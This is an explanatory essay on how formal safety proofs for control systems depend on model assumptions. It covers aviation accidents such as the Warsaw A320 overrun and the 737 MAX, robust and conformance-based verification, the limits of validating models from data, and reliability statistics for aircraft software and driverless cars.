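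On 14 September 1993, the crew of a Lufthansa A320 heard that earlier arrivals had met wind shear, a sudden change of wind, on the approach to Warsaw. Following the flight manual, they flew the approach about 20 knots above the minimum speed recommended for the aircraft's weight. The wind reported by the tower would have given them a headwind of about 9 knots, but a weather front was crossing the airport, and at touchdown they had a tailwind of about 15 knots.

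The right-hand gear touched down lightly 770 metres along the runway. The left-hand gear came down nine seconds later, at 1,525 metres. Between the two touchdowns, the aircraft was rolling along the runway, but the software still classified it as flying. The pilot tried the wheel brakes, but they did not respond. When the left gear touched, the spoilers and reversers worked at once, but the wheel brakes took about four seconds more on the wet surface. The aircraft left the end of the 2,800-metre runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 metres beyond it. One of the pilots and a passenger died.

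A rough calculation suggests that the software's delay in braking, which people often blame for the overrun, was only part of the cause. After the left gear touched, the aircraft slowed at an average of 1.9 m/s² until the end of the runway, and at that rate it would have stopped in another 360 metres. It had travelled 755 metres in the nine seconds before the left gear touched. But if it had started braking at first contact, it would have been going faster. From 172 knots, its ground speed just before landing, it would have needed almost exactly the 2,030 metres of runway that were left. With the tailwind, the extra speed and the water on the runway, even immediate braking would have left hardly any margin.

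An engineer could have proved that this software never deploys the reversers unless both shock absorbers are compressed, and the proof would have held for the aircraft at Warsaw. But to stop in time, an aircraft needs its spoilers and reversers to open soon after touchdown. To prove that they do, the engineer would have to assume that an aircraft on the runway soon compresses both shock absorbers. At Warsaw, that assumption was false for nine seconds because the aircraft landed gently and unevenly.

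### The Boeing 737 MAX

The most damaging false premise in the 737 MAX was about people. The aircraft's larger engines tended to push its nose up at high angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). To counter this, Boeing added a function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS acted only in manual flight, with the flaps retracted and the angle above a threshold. NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) explains that a high reading from either of the two sensors was enough to trigger it. If the pilot trimmed the nose back up and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed it down again five seconds later.

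On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX read about 20° higher than the right one from the start of the flight. MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software, pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered it each time, but only partly in the last few instances. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX jumped to 74.5°, 59° higher than the right one, and all 157 people on board died. Both aircraft had a second sensor that gave a different reading from the faulty one, but MCAS did not compare the two.

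Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate when it shouldn't. It classed the hazard as "major", two steps below "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, immediately trim the aircraft, and follow the procedure they had memorised for a runaway stabiliser. These assumptions were consistent with the FAA's guidance, and Boeing used them for all its aircraft. The classification determined how reliable the supporting systems had to be, so optimistic assumptions about pilots also relaxed the requirements on the equipment that supplied MCAS with data.

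Boeing tested the assumption with pilots in a simulator, but the engineers moved the simulated stabiliser directly and did not simulate a fault that would make MCAS move it. The pilots felt the control column grow heavy, saw the trim wheel turn, and had little else to deal with. In the real flights, the false sensor reading also triggered warnings that the simulator tests had not included. The stick shaker vibrated the control column to warn of a stall, and other alerts indicated that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

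Some evidence supports Boeing's position. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault. After several nose-down movements, the captain used the cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's motor, and the crew landed safely. The assumed response was therefore possible, but even that captain reconnected the motor once before leaving it off. The Ethiopian crew apparently used the switches too, when the aircraft was already badly out of trim, and the recorder data suggest that someone later switched the motor back on. The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently and that none of their responses matched the assumptions. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, described a gap between the assumptions used to certify the aircraft and what the crews experienced.

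The runaway-stabiliser procedure was also based on a particular kind of failure. Boeing reasoned that pilots would recognise a continuous nose-down movement as a runaway, but MCAS moved the stabiliser for nine or ten seconds, stopped, and began again after the pilot had corrected it, which looks different from the cockpit.

The ACAS X proofs make a similar assumption about how quickly pilots react, but they specify five seconds. "Immediate action" is harder to prove wrong because it gives no number. But even a precise reaction time needs evidence from pilots who are also dealing with the other problems the same fault would cause.

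## Can a proof be widened to cover errors in its model?

The ACAS X proofs cover every pilot delay up to five seconds, so they apply to a pilot who responds after two. Engineers can treat any doubtful part of a model the same way, by replacing its exact value with a set of possible values and proving safety for all of them. The controller must then follow a stricter rule.

### The repaired tank

In the original model of the water tank, the level changes at exactly the commanded rate. Suppose instead that the real flow may differ from the command by up to $D$ litres per second, and that the difference may vary from moment to moment:

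$$x' = f + w, \qquad |w| \le D.$$

If a cycle starts at level $x_0$, then after $t \le \varepsilon$ seconds the level is at most $x_0 + (f + D)\,t$. This never exceeds $m$ if the controller keeps to

$$f \;\le\; \frac{m-x}{\varepsilon} - D,$$

and the induction over cycles works as before. For the valve that delivers 5% too much, $D = 0.05$ is enough, because the inlet pipe limits commands to 1 litre per second. With 9 litres in the 10-litre tank and a decision every second, the controller may now command 0.95 litres per second. The valve delivers 0.9975, and the tank does not overflow. The price is that the controller has to stop filling at 9.95 litres.

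A larger $D$ makes the rule stricter, and above a certain size it makes a safety proof impossible. When the tank is full, the rule requires $f \le -D$, but the drain removes at most 1 litre per second. If $D$ is greater than 1, no flow meets both conditions. A different rule would not help, because the unwanted inflow could exceed what the drain can remove.

KeYmaera X would still accept the formula for $D = 1.2$. In differential dynamic logic, a run that fails a test is discarded, so a full tank has no runs left that could violate the safety property. Someone has to check separately that the controller always has a permitted action.

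Mitsch and Platzer repair their own example against three errors at once. The sensor may be wrong by up to $u$ litres, the valve may deliver up to $d$ times the commanded flow, and the controller's clock may run slow by a fraction $c$. With $x_s$ for the level that the sensor shows, the limit on the flow becomes

$$f \;\le\; \frac{m - x_s - u}{d\,\varepsilon}\,(1-c).$$

If the sensor is off by 0.05 litres and the valve and clock by 5% each, a controller that reads 9 litres may command at most 0.86 litres per second, where the original rule allowed 1.

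A slow valve needs a different kind of bound. Suppose the real flow $g$ follows the command with a short lag, $g' = (f - g)/\tau$, where $\tau$ is 0.05 seconds. Just after the command changes from $+1$ to $-1$, the flow differs from the command by 2 litres per second. To cover this valve, $D$ would have to be 2, which leaves no usable rule. But the error decays so quickly that it adds at most $2\tau = 0.1$ litres of water. If the tank starts with that much room, the rule $f \le (m - x - 0.1)/\varepsilon$ keeps it from overflowing. The proof uses the quantity $x + \tau g$, which changes at exactly the commanded rate. So the engineer has to choose the right kind of error set, as well as its size.

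### Errors with dynamics of their own

Control engineers have a general tool for errors like the slow valve, the small-gain theorem, which *Robust Online Control with Model Misspecification* (2021) credits to George Zames in 1966. They divide the real system into a known part $M$ and an unknown part $\Delta$, each of which feeds its output to the other. The gain of a part is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal, where the size of a signal is the square root of its total energy. If both parts are stable and

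$$\text{gain}(M) \times \text{gain}(\Delta) < 1,$$

then the whole loop is stable. A disturbance shrinks every time it goes round the loop, so its echoes add up to a finite total.

The theorem requires no equations for $\Delta$. The unknown part can contain any number of hidden variables, provided someone can bound its gain. *Network Effects on Robustness of Dynamic Systems* (2019) explains that the condition is also necessary when $M$ is linear and does not change over time. If the condition fails, some $\Delta$ within the bound makes the loop unstable.

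In Doyle's example of a fragile optimal controller, with $q = \sigma = 60$, his formulas give $M$ a gain of 100. The theorem therefore covers every actuator error with a gain below 1%, including lags and delays that a single multiplier cannot represent. Doyle's limit for an actuator that is too strong was also 1%. The two limits agree because, according to *Localization Phenomena in Large-Scale Networked Systems* (2024), a constant error of size $1/\text{gain}(M)$ is enough to destabilise the loop if $M$ amplifies constant signals the most. For an actuator that is too weak, the theorem's limit is stricter than necessary, since the loop would tolerate an error of almost 7%.

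A proof that uses only the size of a model's error can fail to cover feedback gains that keep the loop stable, as the plant of Rohrs and colleagues shows. The fast stage that their designer left out multiplies the plant's response by $1 + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ has a gain of about 1.16. For a fixed negative feedback gain $k_y$, the modelled part of the loop has gain $2|k_y|/(1 + 2|k_y|)$. The small-gain condition therefore guarantees stability only for $k_y$ down to about $-3.2$, although the loop is stable down to about $-17$.

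That answer is cautious, but the designer who trusted the first-order model had none. One number about the missing stage would have been enough to choose a sensible lower limit for $k_y$. The calculation applies only to fixed gains, so it does not prove the adaptive controller stable. Stability is also weaker than safety, because it means only that signals stay bounded. An engineer still has to show that the bound is smaller than the distance to the wall.

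### Guarantees that weaken gradually

The original, unrepaired rule for the tank still limits the water level when the valve is wrong by up to $D$. Suppose $m$ is a line painted below the rim. A cycle that starts below the line can end at most $D\varepsilon$ above it. Above the line, the rule requires the controller to drain the tank, so as long as $D$ is no more than 1, the level never exceeds $m + D\varepsilon$. With $D = 0.05$ and a decision every second, the water rises at most 50 millilitres above the line, however long the valve stays faulty.

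Control theorists call this property input-to-state safety. For a safe set $h(x) \ge 0$ and disturbances no larger than $\delta$, it requires that the system never leave the larger set

$$h(x) \ge -\gamma(\delta),$$

where $\gamma$ is an increasing function with $\gamma(0) = 0$. The guaranteed set therefore grows with the disturbance and shrinks back to the original one when the disturbance vanishes, as *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) requires. For the tank, $h = m - x$ and $\gamma(\delta) = \varepsilon\delta$. The name is confusing because the "input" is the disturbance and has nothing to do with the controller's command. *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (2021) proposes "disturbance-to-state safety" instead and traces controllers of this kind back to 2006.

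A designer can reduce the growth by making the controller push harder. Suppose that in the model the controller ensures $h' \ge -\alpha h$ for some positive number $\alpha$, and that a disturbance of up to $\delta$ adds itself to the command. If $L$ measures how strongly the command affects $h$, the disturbance can lower $h'$ by up to $|L|\delta$. The designer adds an extra term $\kappa L$ to the command, which raises $h'$ by $\kappa L^2$. Then

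$$h' \;\ge\; -\alpha h + \kappa L^2 - |L|\,\delta \;\ge\; -\alpha h - \frac{\delta^2}{4\kappa},$$

so $h$ never falls below $-\delta^2/(4\alpha\kappa)$. Doubling $\kappa$ halves the intrusion, if the motors can deliver the larger commands. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) uses a construction of this kind for humanoid robots.

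The argument works only for disturbances that act through the same channel as the command, and it is useful only if crossing the boundary slightly is harmless. An aircraft that cuts slightly into another's 500-ft circle has not hit anything, but a car that goes slightly past $d = 0$ has hit the wall.

### The worst case as an opponent

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability already includes an opponent who chooses the disturbance. The disturbance can represent wind or another pilot's actions, but it can also represent errors in the model, as it does in *Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2024). If the controller can keep the modeled system safe from some state against every disturbance the opponent is allowed to choose, it can also keep the real system safe from there, as long as those disturbances include every real error.

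The rules of the game favour the opponent, because the disturbance at each instant may depend on the command the controller has just given, though not on future commands (*Estimation-Aware Reachability*, 2026). This makes no difference in the tank, because the command and the disturbance add up and the worst disturbance is always $+D$. It matters when the worst disturbance depends on the command, as with a fault that could reverse the controller's steering in either direction.

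Treating a variable as a disturbance can also make a calculation possible. In *Fast Reachable Set Approximations via State Decoupling Disturbances*, Chen, Herbert and Tomlin (2016) let the opponent choose the values of variables that the model could describe. The computer no longer has to track those variables, so it needs a far smaller grid. The paper proves that the result errs on the safe side, because the opponent could always choose the variables' real motion. But the opponent can also make the variables jump in ways they never would in reality, so the method may reject safe states.

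Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, tried the game on a small quadrotor that was learning to fly up and down near the ground. In the safety analysis, they modelled the quadrotor as a point with mass and treated the rest of its behaviour as part of the disturbance. The quadrotor learned its task without crashing. The researchers then switched on a fan, which produced a disturbance the quadrotor had not met before, and showed that it could hit the ground even under a controller designed for the worst case, which had not included the fan. Fisac and colleagues write that a designer must choose between wide bounds on the error, which shrink the safe region, and narrow ones, which may make the guarantee inapplicable to the real system.

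### A model that contains the real system

All these methods rely on the real system's behaviour being among the behaviours that the model allows. Researchers call a precise version of this requirement conformance, and for safety the most useful form is reachset conformance. Let $S_T$ be the real system and $S_M$ the model. For a given starting state and sequence of commands, let $\mathcal{Y}_k(S)$ be the set of all outputs that the system $S$ could produce at time step $k$. The model is reachset-conformant if, for every starting state and command sequence in use,

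$$\mathcal{Y}_k(S_T) \subseteq \mathcal{Y}_k(S_M) \quad \text{at every step } k.$$

Safety then carries over from the model to the real system, because if none of the model's possible outputs is unsafe, none of the real system's is either. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) describes the condition as both necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties. It is necessary because if the real system can produce even one output that the model cannot, a safety property that forbids only that output holds for the model and not for the real system. A particular property may still hold without conformance, as it did for the half-full tank with the faulty valve.

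Stronger conformance relations between a model and a real system allow more kinds of property to carry over from the model to the system. *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff, 2026) illustrates this with a pendulum that hangs at rest until a jolt moves it to an angle of $+a$ or $-a$. In the model it stays there, so the next two readings agree. A real pendulum that always swung to the opposite side between the two readings would have the same possible outputs at each step, $+a$ or $-a$, so the model would be reachset-conformant to it. But the property "both readings agree" would hold for the model and fail for the pendulum. Trace conformance rules this out by requiring the model to reproduce every full sequence of real outputs. Simulation conformance also requires it to match the internal states.

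The stronger relations usually require a model that allows more behaviour, which makes the proofs more conservative. Reachset conformance is enough for a rule against unsafe outputs, because the rule applies to each moment separately. *Efficiently Obtaining Reachset Conformance for the Formal Analysis of Robotic Contact Tasks* (2024) adds that the alternatives to reachset conformance are harder to achieve for robots with arbitrary disturbances and noisy sensors.

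### Building the model from parts

Different companies often make the parts of a machine and may finish them at different times. *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lützow, Urbano and colleagues, 2026) proves that connecting conformant models of the parts gives a conformant model of the whole. The theorem covers parts connected in series, in parallel and in feedback loops, in any combination.

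The case study was a car brake. A hydraulic unit produces pressure, and the brake pads turn that pressure into torque. If the hydraulic model allows every pressure the real unit can produce, the friction model receives all the real pressures and perhaps some that never occur. The friction model's reachable set therefore contains every torque the real brake can produce. The same argument works for a feedback loop, one time step at a time, provided each input depends only on earlier outputs.

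This can save a lot of work. If a machine has five parts and each comes in four versions, there are 1,024 possible machines, but engineers need only 20 models of parts.

Lützow and colleagues recorded eight stops on a test bench, each from the equivalent of 100 km/h. They varied the temperature, wetted the brake in two of the tests, and let it corrode for several days before another. A conventional model with fixed parameters could be fitted well to any one stop, but no single model fitted all eight. By their count, building a separate model for every combination of these conditions would take 96 measurement campaigns.

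The researchers instead took one physical model, let six of its numbers vary within bounds, and computed the smallest bounds that accounted for six of the stops. Three of the bounds were zero. The number that governs how fast the pressure follows the command was fitted at 2.66 and could vary by 1.30 either way. The resulting sets also contained the two stops that the researchers had held back.

They then doubled a gain in the software that controls the pressure and recorded a ninth stop. Pressure built up faster, and between 0.2 and 0.4 seconds the old model, though deliberately generous, no longer fully covered the measurements. Widening that bound from 1.30 to 1.71, and another from 0.27 to 0.73, covered the new stop.

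To test the composition theorem, they used a small neural network as a black-box model of the hydraulic unit, modelled the friction separately, and connected the two. The combined model contained all eight original stops, but it predicted a wider range of torques than the physical model fitted as a whole, because the theorem combines every possible pressure error with every possible friction error, even if the two never occur together.

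The paper also gives a statistical guarantee for new stops made under similar conditions. On average, the probability that the model covers one is at least

$$1 - \frac{p}{n+1},$$

where $p$ is the number of bounds that the engineers fitted and $n$ the number of tests. For six bounds and six tests this is one in seven. The combined model has 21 bounds fitted to eight tests, which gives a negative number and therefore no guarantee. It would take 419 tests to reach 95%. Lützow and colleagues present the bench as a demonstration and acknowledge that a useful guarantee would need considerably more tests, with varied braking commands as well.

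### What a wider set costs

Covering a wider set of possible conditions makes controllers more cautious, sometimes too cautious to be useful. At 20 m/s, a car that can count on braking at 8 m/s² needs 25 metres to stop. If the set includes icy roads, on which the car may brake at only 1 m/s², it needs 200 metres. A controller that always kept 200 metres clear would be safe on any road in the set, but it would be unusable in town traffic. The game proof for ACAS X also required stricter starting conditions.

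The proofs also become longer. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) counts the proof steps used to generate programs that compare a system with its model during operation. For a water tank, the number rose from 676 to 1,864 when the valve could be wrong, and to 1,383 when only the sensor could. A model of a robot avoiding obstacles with an imperfect sensor took 152,810 steps and about half an hour of computing. A computer does this extra work, and the amount is manageable.

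The more serious difficulty is that the set is also an assumption. The repaired proof replaces the assumption $x' = f$ with the assumption $|x' - f| \le D$. Similarly, the sensor proofs in the 2018 paper assume that no reading is wrong by more than a stated amount. A plausible allowance for an angle-of-attack sensor might be a few degrees, but the one on the Ethiopian 737 MAX was wrong by about 59°. Removing the limit doesn't solve the problem, because, as Mitsch and Platzer point out, no controller can guarantee safety if the real system may depart from the model without bound.

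Engineers reply that a generous bound is much easier to justify than an exact model. A manufacturer can test a thousand valves and promise that none is off by more than 5%, but nobody can show that a valve delivers exactly what the controller commands. The braking car's proof likewise needed only a lower bound on the braking rate. The new assumption is also strictly weaker than the old one, since an exact model is the case $D = 0$.

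The reply is sound when the bound the evidence supports is smaller than the error the controller can overcome. The tank shows how a well-supported bound can be too large. The pipes limit the net flow to between $-1$ and $+1$ litre per second, so the error is never more than 2 litres per second, whatever goes wrong with the valves. Establishing that bound takes hardly any evidence, but the certificate requires $D$ to be at most 1.

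If only the inlet valve can fail, the worst error is 1 litre per second, when the valve sticks fully open after the controller has signalled it to close. The certificate still holds in that case, but the controller has to stop filling at 9 litres. To rely on the certificate, the engineer needs evidence that the drain will still open when the inlet valve is stuck. If both valves run on the same power supply, that evidence may be hard to find, and it would be easier to fit an overflow pipe, which has no valve.

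## Can measurements show that the model is right?

The repaired tank is safe if the real flow never differs from the command by more than $D = 0.05$ litres per second. An engineer can test this assumption with a flow meter. If an accurate meter shows a difference of 0.06 even once, the assumption is false. If a thousand readings all show less than 0.05, the difference may still exceed that at a flow, temperature or valve age that nobody has tested.

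Measurements can show that a model is wrong, but they can't prove that it is right. How strongly a good test record supports the model depends on where the engineer measured and what else is known about the plant.

### Refuting a model that allows for error

An exact model is easy to refute because real readings never match it perfectly. It is less obvious how to test a model that allows for both sensor noise and plant error. In *Model Validation*, Roy Smith and John Doyle (1992) turn the test into a question that a computer can answer. Given a record of commands and measurements, they ask whether any combination of noise and plant error within the model's bounds could make the model produce exactly that record. If none could, the model is wrong.

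For example, suppose the tank's model allows the valve to be off by 5% and the flow meter by 0.02 litres per second. At a command of 1 litre per second, the meter shows 1.08. The two allowances add up to 0.07, so the reading refutes the model. The model would allow a reading of 1.06, and the smallest errors that explain it use 86% of each allowance. Smith and Doyle suggest repeating this calculation while a plant is in service. A gradual rise in the percentage may mean that the plant is wearing out, and a sudden jump may mean that something has broken.

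The test has the considerable strength of assuming nothing about the real plant, but passing it is only weak evidence that the model is right. Smith and Doyle call "model validation" a misleading term because, strictly speaking, one can only invalidate a model, and an earlier version of their paper was called *Model Invalidation* (1989). They write that a model that accounts for every experiment so far provides "some confidence, but little hard information".

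The data also don't show how much of the discrepancy comes from the valve and how much from the meter. An engineer could attribute the extra 0.06 mostly to the valve or, by assuming more noise, entirely to the meter. The difference matters in a feedback loop because an error in the plant, such as the valve's, can make a stable linear loop unstable, but noise alone cannot. Experiments at other commands help to separate the two errors. At a command of 0.2 litres per second, a 5% valve error shrinks to 0.01, while the meter's error stays the same size.

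### Good fits for bad reasons

The earth sciences had a similar dispute with higher political stakes. In the early 1990s, American agencies were using computer models to predict how radioactive waste would behave at proposed disposal sites such as Yucca Mountain in Nevada. The US Department of Energy defined validation as determining that a model "indeed reflects the behavior of the real world". In *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences* (1994), Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz argued that nobody can determine this for a natural system.

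If a model is right, its predictions will match the data, but a match does not imply that the model is right, because other models may produce the same predictions. Two errors in one model can also cancel. Suppose the tank's valve delivers 5% too much and a crack leaks 0.05 litres per second. At a command of 1 litre per second, the level rises at exactly the rate given by the original model, so every measurement at that setting agrees with $x' = f$. If someone then mends the crack, the tank will fill faster than the model predicts and can overflow.

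Natural systems are also open, meaning that their behaviour depends on things that the model leaves out or that scientists only partly know. A groundwater model needs the porosity of all the rock, but geologists can sample only some of it. Modellers usually adjust such numbers until the output fits the data. Some then test the model on data they have held back, but Oreskes and colleagues observe that this test usually leads to further adjustment, which makes it part of the fitting. They add that errors too small to notice in the historical record can become large over a longer period. The adaptive controllers that drifted for several minutes before becoming unstable had the same problem on a shorter timescale.

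Oreskes and colleagues prefer to say that data "confirm" a model, meaning that agreement between the data and the model makes the model more probable, especially when the observations are many and varied.

Taken strictly, their argument rules out certainty about any general statement concerning the physical world, so it applies equally to a good model of a valve and a bad model of an aquifer. The dispute is also partly about what "validation" means. Rykiel (1996) found ecologists variously describing it as essential, possible and impossible. A safety proof requires less than the Department of Energy's definition does, because it needs only a bound on the model's error, not a faithful account of the underlying processes. But that bound must also hold in states where nobody has taken measurements.

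### Two cars with the same test record

Suppose engineers measure a car's braking rate at 5, 10, 15 and 20 m/s and get 8 m/s² each time. These measurements fit a car that brakes at 8 m/s² at every speed, but they also fit a car whose brakes do nothing between 16 and 18 m/s. If both cars start braking at 20 m/s with a wall ahead, the first stops in time, while the second slows to 18 m/s and hits the wall at that speed. A program that has only the measurements must give the same answer for both cars, so it must either certify the car that crashes or fail to certify the one that stops safely.

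Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*, turned this idea into a theorem. Their real system moves in steps according to

$$x_{t+1} = f_0(x_t, u_t) + r(x_t, u_t),$$

where $f_0$ is the known model and $r$ its unknown error. Each measurement reveals $r$ at one combination $z = (x, u)$ of state and command, apart from some bounded noise. A certifier receives the model, the measurements and a fixed sequence of commands. It either declines to answer or returns a tube, which is a set of possible states for each step. One would like a certifier to have three properties:

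- It is sound, so the tube contains the real trajectory for every error $r$ that fits the measurements.
- It is informative, so the tube has a finite width.
- It is unrestricted, so it assumes nothing about $r$ away from the measured points.

Huang and colleagues call their result a trilemma because no deterministic certifier can have all three properties once the plan passes through an unmeasured point.

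The proof constructs two systems like the two cars. Take any smooth error $r_0$ that fits the measurements, and follow the plan until it reaches an unmeasured point $z_\tau$. Draw a ball around $z_\tau$, small enough to contain no measured point and no other point on the plan's path. Let $\varphi$ be a smooth bump that equals 1 at $z_\tau$ and 0 outside the ball, and define

$$r^{+} = r_0 + a\varphi, \qquad r^{-} = r_0 - a\varphi,$$

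with the bump added to a single coordinate that matters for safety, such as position. The two errors agree at every measured point, so the certifier receives the same data and returns the same tube. The two systems also move together until step $\tau$. One step later they are $2a$ apart, and a tube that contains both must extend at least $a$ to either side of its centre. Since $a$ can be any number, no finite tube is wide enough.

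The ball can be as small as necessary, so the theorem also applies to plans that run between closely spaced measurements. Taking more measurements does not help without an assumption about what happens between them.

Such a bump is usually absurd as physics, and the obvious remedy is to assume that the error changes smoothly. A second theorem shows that some width is still unavoidable. If smoothness limits the bump to a height $a$, the tube at the end of the plan must have a half-width of at least

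$$a\,g - C a^2,$$

where $g$ is the factor by which the rest of the plan magnifies a small displacement and $C$ corrects for the curvature of the dynamics. In a simulated car, the largest such minimum that the researchers found was only about 4 centimetres. A correct smoothness assumption may therefore remove most of the difficulty.

### Certificates that depend on smoothness

Huang and colleagues built a certifier called ForeReach that takes the smoothness assumption as an input. The user supplies a Lipschitz bound $L$, the fastest rate at which the model's error can change as the state or command changes. If a car brakes at 8 m/s² from 20 m/s, and the braking rate changes by at most 0.1 m/s² for every 1 m/s of speed, then at 30 m/s it must lie between 7 and 9. With several measurements, all the resulting limits apply at once. For a single variable,

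$$\max_i\,\big[r_i - \sigma - L\,|z - z_i|\big] \;\le\; r(z) \;\le\; \min_i\,\big[r_i + \sigma + L\,|z - z_i|\big],$$

where $r_i$ is the error measured at $z_i$ and $\sigma$ is the largest possible measurement noise. ForeReach adds this range to the model's motion at every step, using zonotopes to represent the reachable sets. It issues a certificate only if the tube avoids every obstacle and stays inside the region for which the user has declared $L$.

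ForeReach also compares the measurements in pairs. If two measured errors differ by more than $L\,|z_i - z_j| + 2\sigma$, then $L$ or $\sigma$ is wrong, and it declines. This is an invalidation test in Smith and Doyle's sense, so passing it does not show that $L$ is correct.

The researchers first tried ForeReach on a simulated point mass. Above a certain speed, the real system had drag and a sideways push that the model left out. They compared ForeReach with a simpler method that fits one error bound to all the measurements and applies it everywhere. The simpler method certified every plan that entered an unmeasured region, but none of the real trajectories stayed inside its tubes, and half of the certified plans were unsafe. ForeReach certified none of these plans. It certified 99.8% of the safe plans along a corridor where there were measurements.

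The next test used a simulated car with six state variables, whose tyres ran out of grip in hard turns. The researchers supplied measurements from hard turns in one direction and tested plans that turned hard in the other. As the number of measurements rose from 25 to 400, the share of these trajectories inside the simpler method's tubes fell from 42% to 4.5%, because the tubes became narrower without any new evidence about the other direction. For turns in the measured direction, the share of safe plans that ForeReach certified rose from 49% to 98%.

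The location of the measurements also mattered when a neural network chose the plans. ForeReach certified 69.5% of the safe plans with 400 measurements on a fixed grid, and 97.1% when the same number were placed where the network tended to drive.

These results depend on a correct $L$. The researchers could check theirs against the exact equations of the simulated systems, but nobody has exact equations for a real car. In another test, they supplied a bound that was too small by a factor of about 32. The measured points all lay where the error was flat, and the error grew steeply only at higher speeds, so the pairwise comparison found no contradiction. The tube was too narrow, and ForeReach certified a plan that hit the obstacle. Three established methods for estimating $L$ from data all returned zero, so they would not have helped.

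When the researchers added measurement noise, ForeReach rejected the plan, but only because the noise had widened the tube. Even after they halved the faulty bound, the comparison revealed the fault in only 9 of 140 conditions. I think this is the most important experiment in the paper, because an engineer would have had a valid proof, consistent data and no warning.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives error bounds without assuming smoothness. Suppose engineers predict a car's stopping distance in 99 test stops and record how far off each prediction is. They take the 95th smallest error, say 1.2 metres, as the allowance for the next stop. If the next stop is like the others, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among all 100 errors, so it has at least a 95% chance of being 1.2 metres or less. For $n$ tests and an accepted failure probability $\alpha$,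 the engineers would use the error whose rank is $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up.

The argument holds for any model, however bad, and any distribution of errors. It requires only exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the order of the cases, including the new one, would not change their joint probabilities. If all 99 stops were on dry roads and the next is on ice, this condition fails and the 95% figure no longer applies, but no one could detect the failure from measurements of the 99 dry stops alone.

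The condition can also fail when the road stays the same. A planner that searches for the fastest route past an obstacle tends to pick plans for which the model is too optimistic, so the chosen plan is not random. Huang and colleagues similarly note that the guarantee is an average over random cases, and that a guarantee for a selected plan needs a further assumption.

In 2026 Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou published a version of the method meant for changed conditions. It gives more weight to measurements near the planned states and lowers the guaranteed probability as the distance from the data grows. Huang and colleagues applied its equations to their simulated car. With 100 measurements or fewer, too few lay near the planned states, so the error bound was infinite. With 400, the bounds were finite, but the typical deduction from the guaranteed probability was 30.55. The car was therefore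 guaranteed to stay within its bounds with a probability of at least $1 - 30.55 = -29.55$, which is uninformative because a probability can't be negative.

Huang and colleagues tested a reduced version of the method, with several parts replaced by simpler ones and without its ability to gather data while running. But nobody will rely on a useless guarantee, so it is better than the simpler method's false certificates.

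### Three billion hours

One could also run the whole system, without relying on the model, until the absence of failures becomes convincing. This works well for modest requirements, but safety-critical aircraft systems are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites an estimate that, even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one-in-ten chance of such a failure over 30 years from a single critical system, and an aircraft has many.

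If failures occur at random at a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability of seeing none in $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$. To support a rate below $10^{-9}$ per hour with 95% confidence, a test has to be so long that a system with exactly that rate would pass it only 5% of the time:

$$e^{-10^{-9}\,t} = 0.05, \qquad t = 10^{9} \times \ln 20 \approx 3.0 \times 10^{9}\ \text{hours}.$$

The test would have to run for about 342,000 years without a failure. Running a thousand copies at once would cut that to about 342 years, but a single failure in any copy would invalidate the result.

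In 1993, Butler and Finelli at NASA examined the possible shortcuts in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. One is to fix faults as they appear and extrapolate the improvement. They did this for a test program whose failure rate had fallen steadily over six repairs. On that trend, the failure rate would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

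Another shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on. If each fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would imply. Better programs might fail independently, but to show this, testers would have to wait for joint failures almost as rare as the ones the designers want to rule out. Butler and Finelli conclude that in such experiments "negative results are possible, but never positive results", much as Smith and Doyle had said about models.

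Littlewood and Strigini ask what a rational person should believe after $t_0$ hours without a failure. Someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate should put the probability of surviving another $t$ hours at

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}.$$

After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only one half. Anyone who wants even odds of a million hours after testing for only a thousand must essentially believe in the million before the test begins. Experience with similar products can support that belief a little, but if a development method has succeeded $n$ times out of $n$, the same reasoning gives a probability of only $(n+1)/(n+2)$ that it will succeed the next time, or about 92% after ten successes.

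### What 271 million miles can establish

Driverless cars have now driven far enough for some of this arithmetic to be applied to them. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. It estimates that average human drivers would have had about 58 crashes involving a death or serious injury over the same distance on the same kinds of streets, while its cars had 3. A count of 3 could plausibly occur by chance if the expected number were as high as about 9, but not if it were 58.

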